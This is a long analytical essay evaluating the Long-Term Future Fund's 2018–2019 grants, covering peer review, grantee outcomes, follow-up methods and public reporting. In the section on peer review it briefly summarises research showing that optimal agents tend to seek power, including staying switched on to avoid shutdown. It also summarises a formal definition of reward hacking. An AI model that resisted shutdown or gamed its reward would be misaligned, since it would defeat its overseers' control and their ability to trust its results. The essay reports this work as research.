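One enthusiastic reader is also weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. With the same invented chances and ten readers judging the work independently, at least one would be enthusiastic 65% of the time if MIRI had made little progress and 97% of the time if it had made a lot. Someone who learned only that there was an enthusiast would go from 50% to about 60% confidence that MIRI had made a lot of progress. Open Philanthropy had consulted at least a dozen people in 2016, although most of them had not seen this result.

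Academic reviews led Open Philanthropy to give MIRI a smaller grant in 2016, and one review led it to give a larger grant in 2017, which counts against the view that academics will always reject this sort of research. Open Philanthropy made the decision itself both times. Open Philanthropy (2019) named its Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for its next grant to MIRI, which was $2,652,500 over two years.

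Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI were not conveyed well to donors. When Beckstead gave MIRI money from the fund in 2018, he referred donors to Open Philanthropy's write-ups. In April 2019 Habryka recommended another $50,000 and listed Open Philanthropy among the funders whose support for MIRI reassured him. A donor who saw only the list of funders would have taken the $3.75 million as a stronger endorsement than Open Philanthropy had meant to give.

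### Judges from inside the field

MIRI researchers were to assess Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Girardo. They were a natural choice because the three grantees were doing the kind of conceptual work that MIRI had championed, and few other people would have read it patiently. MIRI's staff were the best judges available if MIRI was right about what AI safety needs, but if it was wrong, they would probably have made the same mistake as the grantees. MIRI was also receiving money from the fund in that round, and one of its researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had recommended Girardo. Zhu did not explain what the assessors would look for or whether anyone would publish their conclusions.

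Turner's grant got a different and better check. Habryka thought it very unlikely that work on impact measures would make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches and bring doubtful philosophical assumptions into the field. But other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and he wrote that without them he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. He backed the way Turner worked and explicitly did not endorse the direction of the research. Donors could read about this disagreement among insiders in the published explanation, which a circle that only praised its own work would not have produced.

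By November 2019 the fund was relying heavily on testimonials. Wentworth had attended a summer programme at MIRI, where researchers liked the directions he proposed, and several alignment researchers recommended him. Habryka said one of the main reasons for the grant was that Wentworth had been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and several top researchers had responded with substantial and positive comments.

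Such comments resemble peer review in some ways, with the advantage that anyone can read them. A donor who doubted Habryka's judgement could look up the exchanges, which is impossible with a private testimonial. However, a journal editor asks particular people to look for faults, whereas forum readers comment when they feel like it, and experts may not reply to an idea they think too weak to be worth refuting. Habryka had also helped to build the forum, so he was likely to think well of the discussion there.

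The other three alignment grants to individuals that November depended on personal recommendations. Demski had attended MIRI's summer programmes, and people who worked with him there praised him. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute reported that Kovařík had done well as an intern. For Collman, Habryka relied mostly on referrals and on his trust in Krueger, who would guide the project. He trusted Krueger largely because Krueger had worked with good people.

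Including the April grants, the grant decision or the later assessment relied partly on the opinion of people at MIRI or in its programmes for at least 5 of the 13 individuals in the four rounds. They received $150,000, or 46% of the money that went to individuals for alignment. Each recommendation may have been sound, but if MIRI's taste in research was mistaken, the mistake would have affected nearly half of this money at once, and another MIRI researcher would have been unlikely to catch it.

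Outsiders without academic posts also assessed the field. The best known was Larks, the pseudonymous writer of an annual survey of alignment research and charities. In the 2018 survey, Larks wrote that a GCRI-led paper on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation had "a strong claim to becoming the default reference for the topic". Habryka, who had read the same paper for the April round, thought that GCRI's broad overviews mostly repeated existing work and were harder to read. Baum cited the survey in his reply and explained that a paper with so many co-authors had to avoid bold claims. Larks and Habryka were not academic reviewers and shared most of their assumptions about the future, yet they disagreed about whether a finished paper was useful. Two readers of a one-page plan would probably have disagreed at least as much.

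### What peer reviewers accepted

Turner's later papers are the best test of whether academics would reject research like this. In February 2020, he presented *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper covers the penalty method from his application. In small simulated worlds, agents with the penalty completed their tasks and avoided irreversible damage, even when the researchers chose the extra goals at random. Later that year, at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported similar results in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with modest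 overhead.

His *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, written with four co-authors and published at NeurIPS in 2021, is closer to pure theory. It proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open. For instance, an agent that someone can switch off usually does better by staying on, because it can then reach more outcomes.

Joar Skalse, one of the August 2019 grantees, also published conceptual work at NeurIPS. In 2022 he and three co-authors, including Krueger, proposed a definition of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score on a stand-in goal but lowers its score on the real one. They called a stand-in "unhackable" if raising the score on it can never lower the score on the real goal. They proved that when an agent can choose any strategy, including random mixtures, a stand-in is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as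 when a goal rewards everything equally. Zhu would probably have called this deconfusion research.

It is therefore too sweeping to say that academic reviewers would have rejected conceptual alignment research. They judged work on impact measures more favorably than Habryka had. But Turner and Skalse were doctoral students when they published this work, and they used mathematics that the reviewers knew. Conference reviewers also judge finished papers, not the plans that funders have to assess. We cannot infer from these papers how a panel would have judged Girardo's application.

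Acceptance did not settle whether the work mattered for safety either. Turner has since argued that we can infer little about the behaviour of trained AI systems from his theorem about optimal strategies, and has objected when people cite it as evidence about that behaviour. The reviewers were competent to check the proof and to decide that it would interest other researchers. How much the theorem shows about real systems was a separate question, and Turner himself changed his mind about it.

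Academics were thus well placed to judge whether a result was correct and new, but no better placed than the fund's own contacts to judge whether it would help. That is a good reason to ask their advice, but not to let them decide. The fund could have afforded the advice. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI alone, more than the 80 or so that the committee spent on the whole April round, but a $30,000 grant needs much less time. Two readers working for eight hours each at $85 an hour would cost $1,360, or 4.5% of the grant.

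The best time to ask academics for a review would have been when a grantee applied for more money and had a year's work to show. Finding reviewers would have been easier in some fields than others, but even for Girardo's category theory, the fund could have started by asking the Topos Institute. It gave the institute $50,000 in November 2019, when the founders were bringing leading category theorists together with people working on the long-term future.

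## What became of the grants

In June 2021 Sempere, an outsider, looked up the recipients of the committee's November 2018 and April 2019 grants to find out how the grants had turned out (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $90,000 from the fund over those two rounds for forecasting projects, suggested the idea. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already checked.

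### Sempere's ratings

Sempere worked alone and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the movement's forum. He contacted few people, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn this way. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650. He left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Gooen's two grants were presumably among them.

| Outcome | Grants | Sum | Share of grants | Share of money |
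|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

In his text he called this "a 30 to 40% success rate" and wrote that part of him found it disappointing. The rate in his table is higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%, and 41% of the money) doing as well as expected or better. Counting the five omitted grants as failures would lower this to 39% of 28 grants and 33% of the money, which fits his range, but he wrote that he had excluded those five from the percentages.

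The success rate is 48% if all six grants with very little information failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Weighted by money, the range widens to 41–76%, because these six grants averaged about $48,000 and the others about $30,000. Of the 17 grants that Sempere felt able to judge, 11 (65%) met or beat expectations.

When a reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the published reasons or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. A one-day conference that went ahead as planned could therefore rate as highly as a new theory. The ratings do not measure how much good a grant did, and he considered the lack of any estimate of total value one of the weakest parts of his post.

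That absence matters a great deal for a fund that practises hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few large successes may make up for the rest. Sempere thought a low success rate might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought the rate was high enough to show that the fund was taking too little risk. Another noticed that six grants fell short of expectations and six exceeded them, and concluded that the managers had predicted well. But a further commenter pointed out that the ratings would look the same if a single grant, possibly even one of the disappointing ones, had produced 99% of the benefit.

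The sample also provides little information about alignment research in particular, because it includes forecasting websites, workshops, established organisations and a community space in Moscow. Its total of 28 grants equals the 5 from November 2018 plus the 23 recommended in April 2019, so it apparently includes the two April grants that CEA never paid. Of the 13 individuals funded for alignment work, only the five from April could have been in the sample. The other eight, including John Wentworth and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, received their money later in 2019.

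### Who tended to do well

Sempere found that people who had experience in the work they proposed did significantly better. He suggested a pattern in which people do something unpaid, show they can do it, and later get funded for it. He added that this has tradeoffs. The obvious one is that some capable people cannot afford the unpaid stage.

In reply to a question, Sempere wrote that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare. Most of the individuals with a research direction had produced something an outsider could recognise, and the rest seemed to have had vaguer plans. He warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place as promised. Someone who had read his longer, private version wrote that few of the results were surprising, and that people who had previously done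 something valuable (as opposed to prestigious) went on to do more.

He also changed his mind about the grantees who were hard to find online. At first he took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up with some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. So it would be a mistake to count all six of the "very little information" grants as failures.

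Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. He shared the rest with some of the fund's managers in a private document, which a few of them found at least somewhat useful. He thought most grantees had taken a risk in good faith, and that a public evaluation could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. At least one grantee offered to have their evaluation published. His caution was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check 21 of the 23 ratings.

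### Robert Miles and Kocherga

Robert Miles received $39,000 in April 2019 to make videos about alignment, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he applied. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, or 963,000 in total. Sempere assumed that Miles had received one such grant a year and put the cost at 7 cents a view. Two grants of $39,000 would come to 8 cents a view, and the April grant alone would come to 4 cents.

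Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund could not claim all the credit. Sempere referred to the Shapley value, which divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Miles could not have made the videos without both the grants and the supporters, each source gets half the credit, and the fund's cost doubles from 8 cents to 16 cents per credited view. Sempere considered even 30 cents cheap.

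The bigger uncertainty is how much a view is worth. Sempere wrote that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which nobody had measured. Some of the growth in views would probably have happened anyway, since channels tend to gain viewers over time. Miles later founded AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety. He had hoped that making videos would also turn him into a researcher, but he still mainly explains other people's work.

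Kocherga, the Moscow community space, had received $50,000. Its founder, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020 and it had then become financially independent. During the pandemic it moved its events online, holding 8 to 12 a week with 100 to 120 registrations, and ran some paid training. Matyuhin had been somewhat burnt out but now felt more optimistic about Kocherga's value.

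Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, but remarked that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier. The money kept Kocherga running until it could support itself, as the applicants had said it would, but nobody had shown that any of its visitors went on to affect the long-term future.

### The alignment researchers since 2019

Eight of the 13 individuals funded for alignment work have a later career or body of work that is easy to trace. They received $183,000 of the $326,000.

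| Person | Before the grant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Doctoral student with his own method for limiting side effects | Finished his doctorate, held a research post at Berkeley, then joined Google DeepMind |
| John Wentworth | Former data scientist who posted research online | Still an independent researcher, with further grants |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Offered an internship by MIRI | Co-founded the research organisation Timaeus |
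| Joar Skalse | Co-author of a widely read paper on AI systems that develop their own goals | Took a doctorate at Oxford on how AI systems learn goals |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | Mathematician, just out of an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute | Research post at Carnegie Mellon University on game theory for AI |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | Doctoral student in physics at MIT | Published on complexity at different scales, as he had proposed |
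| Joe Collman | Recommended by people Habryka trusted | Two more grants for independent research |
| Orpheus Lummis | Organiser of an AI safety event | Organises AI safety events and online seminars |

There is no clear public account of what the other five did with their grants. This doesn't show that they were inactive, since Sempere's enquiries turned up unpublished work by people who had looked inactive. MIRI researchers were to assess three of the April grantees, but MIRI does not appear to have published the assessments. The comparison also favours applicants chosen for their forum posts, because they already write in public and the results of their grants are easier to find.

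The table fits Sempere's pattern. Most of the eight had already done some relevant research, and Lummis, who had already run an event, ran more. Four of the eight went on to a doctorate, a research post or their own organisation, so for them the personal grant was a step towards more lasting support, as Habryka had wanted.

Turner also moved away from the research the fund had paid for. After his doctorate he studied how to change the behaviour of a trained language model by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. The change is consistent with Habryka's 2019 doubts about impact measures but does not prove them right. The fund gave Turner at least three grants.

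### Wentworth's theory of abstraction

Wentworth describes his path in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He left his job in late 2018, having already written on LessWrong and worked on some related problems. He tried a few things over the next year before settling on alignment, and received his first grant in late 2019. Two years later he had received several grants from the fund and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each application took him about a day.

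One of those later grants gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds, including AI systems, will tend to settle on the same ways of summarising the world. If the hypothesis is true, people might be able to find concepts such as "person" inside an AI system and use them to direct it. The fund's *May 2021* report credited him with "a huge amount of high-quality work" that had influenced leading researchers.

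His first application had promised a general theory of such summaries. He and a collaborator, David Lorell, reported how far they had got in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Their main result concerns what they call natural latents. Imagine measuring two small regions of a box of gas that are far apart. The temperature is a natural latent for the two regions because it meets two conditions:

1. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by measuring the other.
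2. Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

If Λ is the summary and X₁ and X₂ are the two regions, the first condition is P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The second is that Λ can be computed, at least approximately, from either region alone. A summary that satisfies both contains all the information that travels between the regions. Collisions between molecules quickly destroy all other information, so even a superintelligent observer could predict the distant gas only from quantities such as its energy, volume and number of molecules.

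Wentworth and Lorell wrote that one could reasonably call this the only rigorous foothold on the central problem so far. They said the theory identifies which quantities matter but does not yet yield the laws that connect them, such as the gas laws, or explain how best to represent them. They also did not know how a neural network stores what it has learned about its surroundings, and described that question as wide open. They spent most of 2025 looking for the next foothold.

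Others disagree about how valuable this work is. One commenter on the update, who had stopped following the work closely in mid-2024, thought that the pair generalised from too few examples and that the theory was probably useless. The commenter also argued that concepts like love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them. This objection is serious because a theory of the concepts shared by every mind could leave out the ones people most want an AI system to respect. Another reader, usually critical of theoretical alignment work, made an exception for Wentworth's and wanted someone to fund it.

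Wentworth has been influential within the field. LessWrong lists a score of 302 and 160 comments for a critique of the whole field that he published there in December 2024 under the username johnswentworth. A 2025 review of technical AI safety lists *Natural abstractions* as a separate line of research, with four named researchers and an estimated 1 to 10 people working on it full time. The fund gave $30,000 to a researcher whose agenda a few other people now share. It is not yet known whether that agenda will make any AI system safer.

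### Gietelink Oldenziel and Timaeus

The fund gave Gietelink Oldenziel $30,000 for research on self-reference, but he is now better known for something else. In 2023 he and several colleagues founded Timaeus, which studies how neural networks change during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes how a learner trades accuracy against complexity. In its simplest form, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

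n · L + λ · log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's effective complexity.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, and an elaborate one has an error of 0.09 and a complexity of 50. With n examples, the elaborate solution is better by 0.01 · n for accuracy and worse by 45 · log n for complexity. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution is clearly better overall. The two are equal at about 48,500 examples, and beyond that the learner switches to the elaborate one. This could matter for safety, because a system might behave one way throughout early training and then change fairly suddenly.

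Wentworth and Lorell think their own project probably needs this theory or something like it. A commenter replied that its basic version describes a learner that compares every possible solution, whereas real networks improve by small steps and can miss solutions that small improvements don't lead to. If a solution's parts are useless until all of them are in place, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parts. A solution with 1,000 such parts would therefore take far longer to find than one the network can learn in useful pieces of at most 50 parts. The commenter thought the theory was a good introduction to the more realistic case, which still needed work.

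Timaeus therefore works on a question that alignment researchers take seriously. The 2019 grant's contribution is much less clear, since the grant was for a different subject and came four years earlier. It may have kept Gietelink Oldenziel in the field when he would otherwise have left, or it may have made no difference.

### Related grants

Some grantees in neighbouring subjects also moved into prominent roles. Sören Mindermann, whose doctoral stipend the fund had topped up, became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Tegan McCaslin later helped write the report on a large forecasting tournament about existential risk. The fund had contributed $200,000 to that tournament, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) in *July 2021*.

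David Manheim received $30,000 in August 2019 for work on how companies and governments affect existential risk. He later founded ALTER, an Israeli research organisation that concentrates on AI policy and technical standards. ALTER also pays the salary of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory. According to ALTER (2026), funding from British public bodies and Open Philanthropy covers her work until about the end of 2027.

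The same update illustrates how hard influence is to trace. ALTER had asked language models how likely it was that its 2025 publication on AI auditing had directly or indirectly informed a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The models' estimate was 40%. They had no information about what Hassabis or his staff had read, so the estimate adds little to the resemblance between the two documents.

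### What grantees would have done anyway

To credit a grant with a result, a donor needs to know what would have happened without it. Some grants did not bring anyone into the field. Wentworth had left his job about a year before the fund first paid him. Turner was already writing a thesis on impact measures, and his grant freed him from teaching for one or more terms. Siegenfeld was already studying complex systems under the adviser whose work he proposed to build on.

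A grant can still matter a lot to people like these, because savings run out and it may take a year of full-time work to produce something that other funders notice. But the effective price of each additional year of research rises quickly with the chance that the work would have happened anyway. If a grantee had a 70% chance of doing the same year's research on other money, a $30,000 grant added 0.3 of a year on average, for an effective price of $100,000 per additional year.

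The fund did not end up paying for five of the grants it recommended in 2019, and these offer a little evidence about whether applicants could get money elsewhere. Private donors paid for the two from April, the olympiad books and the former CFAR instructor's year. Of the three from August, the Long-Term Future Fund reported that CFAR and an unnamed individual found other funding and that Jake Coble chose a different project. So every applicant who still wanted the money got it from someone else.

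These cases do not show that most of the other grantees would have done the same. The August applicants dropped out because they had found an alternative, and only the former instructor still needed a donor after CEA refused. That donor already knew of the application, and someone with fewer connections might not have found one.

A grantee's later success does not show that the managers chose well. They funded people who had already impressed researchers, and many such people succeed with or without a particular grant. It would be useful to compare grantees with about equally promising applicants who were not funded, but nobody has done this.

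### Harms that leave no record

Searches for successes also tend to miss harm. A grantee who spends a year on an unproductive idea loses a year of experience or income elsewhere, and that loss doesn't appear in any list of publications. In August 2019 Alex Zhu judged that one young grantee would do more good through a year of self-directed learning than by finishing an undergraduate degree. If a judgement like that is wrong, most of the harm falls on the grantee.

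Other possible harms affect the field, such as the distraction from better approaches that Habryka feared in Turner's case. He also thought, though he was not certain, that work on making current AI systems more capable was generally harmful, even when people concerned about safety did it. Safety research inside large AI companies may make their products safer, and it may also help them build stronger systems sooner. People in the field disagree about which effect is larger, so they would also disagree about whether to count a job at such a company as a success for the fund.

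There is no public evidence that the alignment grants damaged the movement's reputation, the harm readers feared most in 2019. Such damage would be hard to detect, since a donor who quietly stopped giving or a capable student who decided the field was not serious would leave no trace for someone like Sempere to find.

### The reviews that the fund did

The fund mostly looked back at a grant when the recipient applied for another. In November 2019 Habryka recommended $40,000 more for McCaslin. She had sent him drafts on long-range technological forecasting and on how evolution compares with the training of neural networks, and researchers he trusted had spoken well of her. He had promised this review in April, when he had read little of her work.

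The April 2019 grant to Metaculus, a forecasting website, was contested. Habryka had predicted that the site would struggle without a full-time leader. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Metaculus now had one, and Habryka had come to prefer it to its main rival after using it more. The fund gave it another $65,000. This review is useful because Habryka rechecked a specific doubt he had published.

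Collman received a third grant in 2021. In the July 2021 report, the fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that Collman had identified a new problem with AI safety via debate. Collman had also proposed splitting each debater into separate agents, one of which would lack certain information, to improve the debate's outcome. Gleave found this promising but could not assess it fully because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. He would normally have expected clearer results after several years of funding, but he recommended $35,000 because the research was inherently high-risk. He said that concrete output would count for more in any future renewal.

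These reviews were worthwhile, but they covered only people who asked for more money. Someone who had given up, taken a job or found another funder would not apply again, so the fund would learn least about its clearest failures and some of its biggest successes. The fund does not appear to have published any systematic review of the 2018 and 2019 rounds.

Sempere mentioned that grantees sent reviews of their work to CEA, which gave it more information than he had. He suggested that somebody could use these reviews to make evaluations almost automatic. The head of EA Funds welcomed Sempere's post and floated the idea of paying $2,000 for any outside evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. He was wary of paying people in a way that would encourage flattery.

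### A follow-up that would settle more

The cheapest improvement would be to ask every grantee, one year and three years after payment, what they have produced, what they do now, and what they would have done without the grant. Answers to the last question would be unreliable, since grantees may feel they owe the fund something, but they would be better than an outsider's guess. The fund could publish totals without naming anyone, which would avoid the harm that Sempere wanted to prevent.

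Managers could also write down a prediction for each grant when they make it. In August 2019 Habryka guessed, very roughly, that the round was 25% less cost-effective than April's. Nobody can test that guess, because he did not say what he expected any of the grants to achieve. Even a short note giving, say, a 40% chance that the grantee would be working full time on alignment in three years would have let donors see later how well the managers judged people.

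Estimating the effect of the money itself would require following rejected applicants too. The fairest comparison is between people who only just got a grant and people who only just missed one, because the two groups should be similar in most other ways. The committee's numerical scores would have made these people easy to identify, but there were too few of them in 2019. Suppose that 60% of funded applicants were still working on alignment three years later and only 40% of the near misses were. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 95 people in each group, and the whole April 2019 round had fewer than 100 applicants.

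The fund reached that scale later, when it received hundreds of applications a year. Many were for other kinds of work, so the comparison might have needed two or three years of applications. It would still have required little more than a short questionnaire and someone's time to chase the replies.

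## Whether detailed public explanations were worth their cost

Without systematic follow-up, donors had to judge the fund mainly by the reasons its managers published. The managers gave many reasons in their April 2019 post, which one reader found more transparent and informative than a typical report by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of the detail came from Habryka, and several of the other managers' explanations were only two or three sentences long. Habryka also answered, without pay, many of the questions in a thread of more than 180 comments.

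He thought that funders in the movement seldom explained their reasoning to applicants, usually for lack of time. He therefore included his main doubts, so that readers could better predict what he would support later.

### What readers gained

One reader disagreed with some of the decisions but thought significantly better of the fund after seeing how the managers had reached them. Another became more confident that the fund would find small projects that individual donors could not easily reach. The reader who mentioned GiveWell now had an idea of what to propose to the fund. Nobody checked whether the explanations increased donations.

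Grantees could also report back in the thread. The fund had recommended $26,250 for a one-day meeting on biological risk, and two years later the meeting's organisers posted a link in the thread to their own review of the event.

Habryka's feedback to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, an unsuccessful applicant, led to the correction of a factual mistake. The hotel gave almost free lodging to people working on effective altruism projects. Habryka liked it as a safety net for people who wanted to try risky work, but he thought its founders had been too eager for newspaper coverage, which might attract people who only wanted free resources. Greg, who ran the hotel, replied that he had never sought any coverage. *The Economist* had approached the hotel while he was on holiday, and a reporter from *The Times* who had booked a phone call with him turned up at the door with a photographer instead. The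 hotel had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka added a note to his feedback saying that he now considered this criticism mostly false.

Habryka had emailed this feedback before Greg agreed to publish it, so the mistake could have been corrected without publication. Publishing it let other people contribute what they knew. Habryka had also worried that residents might fall under somebody's influence, but a former guest reported that most already had settled views and were unlikely to. Another commenter wanted stricter checks on guests, but moved towards smaller changes after Habryka answered that a high barrier would weaken the safety net for people who had criticised powerful members of the movement.

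### Reasons for rejected applicants

Jeffrey Ladish asked for five months' funding to study whether a project could help civilisation rebuild after a collapse. Habryka wrote that he was more hesitant than enthusiastic, and listed questions whose answers might change his mind. They included whether any disaster was likely to kill more than 90% of people without killing everyone, and whether a recovered civilisation would handle dangerous technology better than the present one.

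Ladish later reported on a couple of months' research. He thought civilisation could plausibly collapse in several ways in the next hundred years, but expected most collapses to end in recovery within decades or a couple of centuries. He thought governments were best placed to prepare, and he had turned to other risks because he lacked the skills and resources for a project on that scale. He also answered Habryka's questions one by one. He had written in his application that a strong case against the project would be useful because it could deter others. The published exchange partly provided such a case, although Ladish did not credit the feedback with changing his plans.

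The exchange with ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a catastrophe, resolved less. Its application concerned disasters that cut off electricity, and cited a model that gave more than 95% confidence that such work was more cost-effective than additional work on AI safety. Habryka replied that ALLFED assumed collapse would lead to food shortages, and that he would have preferred a broader study of how civilisation might collapse.

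ALLFED answered that if a country had enough stored food to keep 10% of its people alive for five years and everyone shared it equally, the food would last six months (10% of 60), and then everyone would starve. ALLFED also described a survey of eight researchers whose estimates of its work's value differed by a factor of nearly 10,000. With opinions that far apart, a clearer application would probably not have changed the decision, but readers could see where the disagreement lay.

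Published reasons can also improve the next application. Seth Baum wrote that if his institute had known how much the audience for its research mattered, it would have covered this in its proposal. Habryka saw the feedback as part of a repeated process because another round was only months away.

Habryka could not keep up with the requests. He warned ALLFED that he had written its feedback faster than the rest and that it was more likely to contain mistakes. He promised a reply within a few days to an applicant who had asked for $12,375 to build a database of people working on existential risk, later apologised for the delay, and eventually said he would answer around the time of the next round. About 75 applicants had received no grant in April, and an hour of feedback for each would have taken nearly as long as the 80 hours the committee had spent on the whole round.

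### What the comments cost

The reader who praised the explanations also warned that they might be the last if Habryka had to defend each one against trivial, uncharitable or rude remarks. Another reader thought EA Funds had struggled to find qualified managers partly because people had treated earlier grantmakers harshly. A third compared some commenters to a parent who answers a grown child's rare phone call by complaining that the child never calls. This reader expected the comments to make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to answer questions about them. Grantees might also refuse to let anyone discuss their cases in public.

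Habryka was more tolerant and wanted people to feel free to share first reactions, because it can be hard to turn a valid objection into a proposed rule. He suggested that they describe what they had observed and how they felt about it before interpreting it or asking for a change. Others wanted commenters to hold back more. One proposed that critics state the policy that would have prevented the problem, for example that managers should not decide on grants to their friends. A prospective applicant argued that grantmakers needed all the criticism they could get, even if it came in bad faith. Someone replied that the quality of the feedback mattered more than the quantity on a post with over 100 comments.

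One reader proposed that the fund pay a manager to answer questions. Habryka thought money would make little difference to him or to most of his colleagues, who had already given up much of what they could earn elsewhere. The reader argued that pay would turn a favour into a duty, and another commenter added that pay would help if a successor had different financial needs. This was a good argument because the fund relied so heavily on one volunteer to explain its decisions.

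Detailed public explanations could also harm grantees, especially independent researchers, who have only their personal reputations to rely on. A future employer who searches for a researcher's name may find a funder's doubts before any of the research. An organisation can survive published doubts about its strategy, and its staff can respond to them.

### The decline in reporting

Habryka wrote shorter explanations for the November 2019 round, and in 2020 he said he was spending less time on the work. Others still provided some detail. Adam Gleave's assessment of Joe Collman's research, published in July 2021, was as frank as most of what Habryka had written. But the fund grew quickly, from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023.

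If explaining a grant and answering questions about it took two hours, the grants of 2020 would have needed 68 hours, and those of the year to March 2023 would have needed 526, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Habryka had estimated that vetting a stranger took 5 to 10 extra hours, so 526 hours could have covered the extra vetting for between 53 and 105 strangers. Part-time managers could not easily do both. At one point the Long-Term Future Fund and the community-building fund had made dozens of grants since their last published reports.

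In 2021 EA Funds told applicants explicitly that public reports were optional. A manager explained that several people had said they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some feared a report would hurt their job prospects, and others did not want it widely known that they were seeking money for mental health support. The manager hoped the fund would become the natural first place for individuals and new organisations to apply, and thought funding more people was worth some loss of transparency.

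A donor proposed a compromise in which the fund would publish totals by type of grant without naming anyone. The donor doubted that personal mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, but pointed out that other people might give more if they knew the fund paid for it. Neither kind of donor could act on their view without knowing what the fund supported. The manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being counted in even very broad categories. The fund had tried anonymous reports before, but these still contained more detail than some grantees wanted.

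Another donor worried that, at worst, donations would go into "mysterious black holes". The new interim head of EA Funds replied that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that public donors did not pay for projects they could not see. He added that EA Funds suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and admitted that, in trying to serve grantees well, it might not be offering donors the best service.

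If EA Funds followed that policy consistently, privacy did ordinary donors little harm, because their money went only to grants they could look up. But one commenter had come to the discussion from a report by EA Funds' animal welfare fund that listed a large undisclosed grant. Another noticed that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, recommended expert-run funds to "most people" and listed four from EA Funds first. In April 2024 a critic found that the recommendation still stood. Most people cannot judge a manager they have never heard of, a complaint Morgan had made in 2019 about the novel. Critics also pointed to the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and asked whether EA Funds could still expect the public to trust funds that did not say where the money went.

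EA Funds still supported openness in principle. Its 2023 fundraising appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, included shaping the movement's norms of transparency, integrity and criticism among its ambitions. The Long-Term Future Fund published another set of recommendations by August 2023. That month it also began a series of posts that showed donors its borderline decisions without exposing anyone, by listing fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. Donors can see from these lists roughly what another gift would fund, which they cannot see from ordinary reports of successful grants. However, because the grantees are fictionalised, outsiders cannot follow up on them.

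People continued to argue about grants that the fund had described publicly. By June 2024, someone had written a forum post questioning a past $100,000 grant for a video game, and a commenter linked to the April 2019 explanations. In spring 2024, someone had also linked to them in another post while asking whether Open Philanthropy should explain its large grants in more than one paragraph.

### Why the explanations became shorter

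Hostile comments in the April thread don't appear to have made Habryka write less. After the discussion died down, he said that he was "quite happy with the reception" and thought the conversations had turned out well, and he wrote long explanations again in August 2019. The other managers' brief explanations can't have been a response to the thread, because they appeared in the post that started it.

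It is hard to generalize from this evidence beyond Habryka, who was unusually willing to argue with strangers. Anyone who read the thread and decided never to become a fund manager would have left no record. Managers who wrote two-sentence explanations in April may have done so because they remembered how donors had treated Beckstead the year before.

Workload fits the dates better. Habryka was already short of time when he answered questions about the April round. Replies he had promised were late, and he cut back before the policy on public reports changed. The number of grants then rose almost eightfold. Relying on one person made the problem worse, since no other manager had written at such length in 2019.

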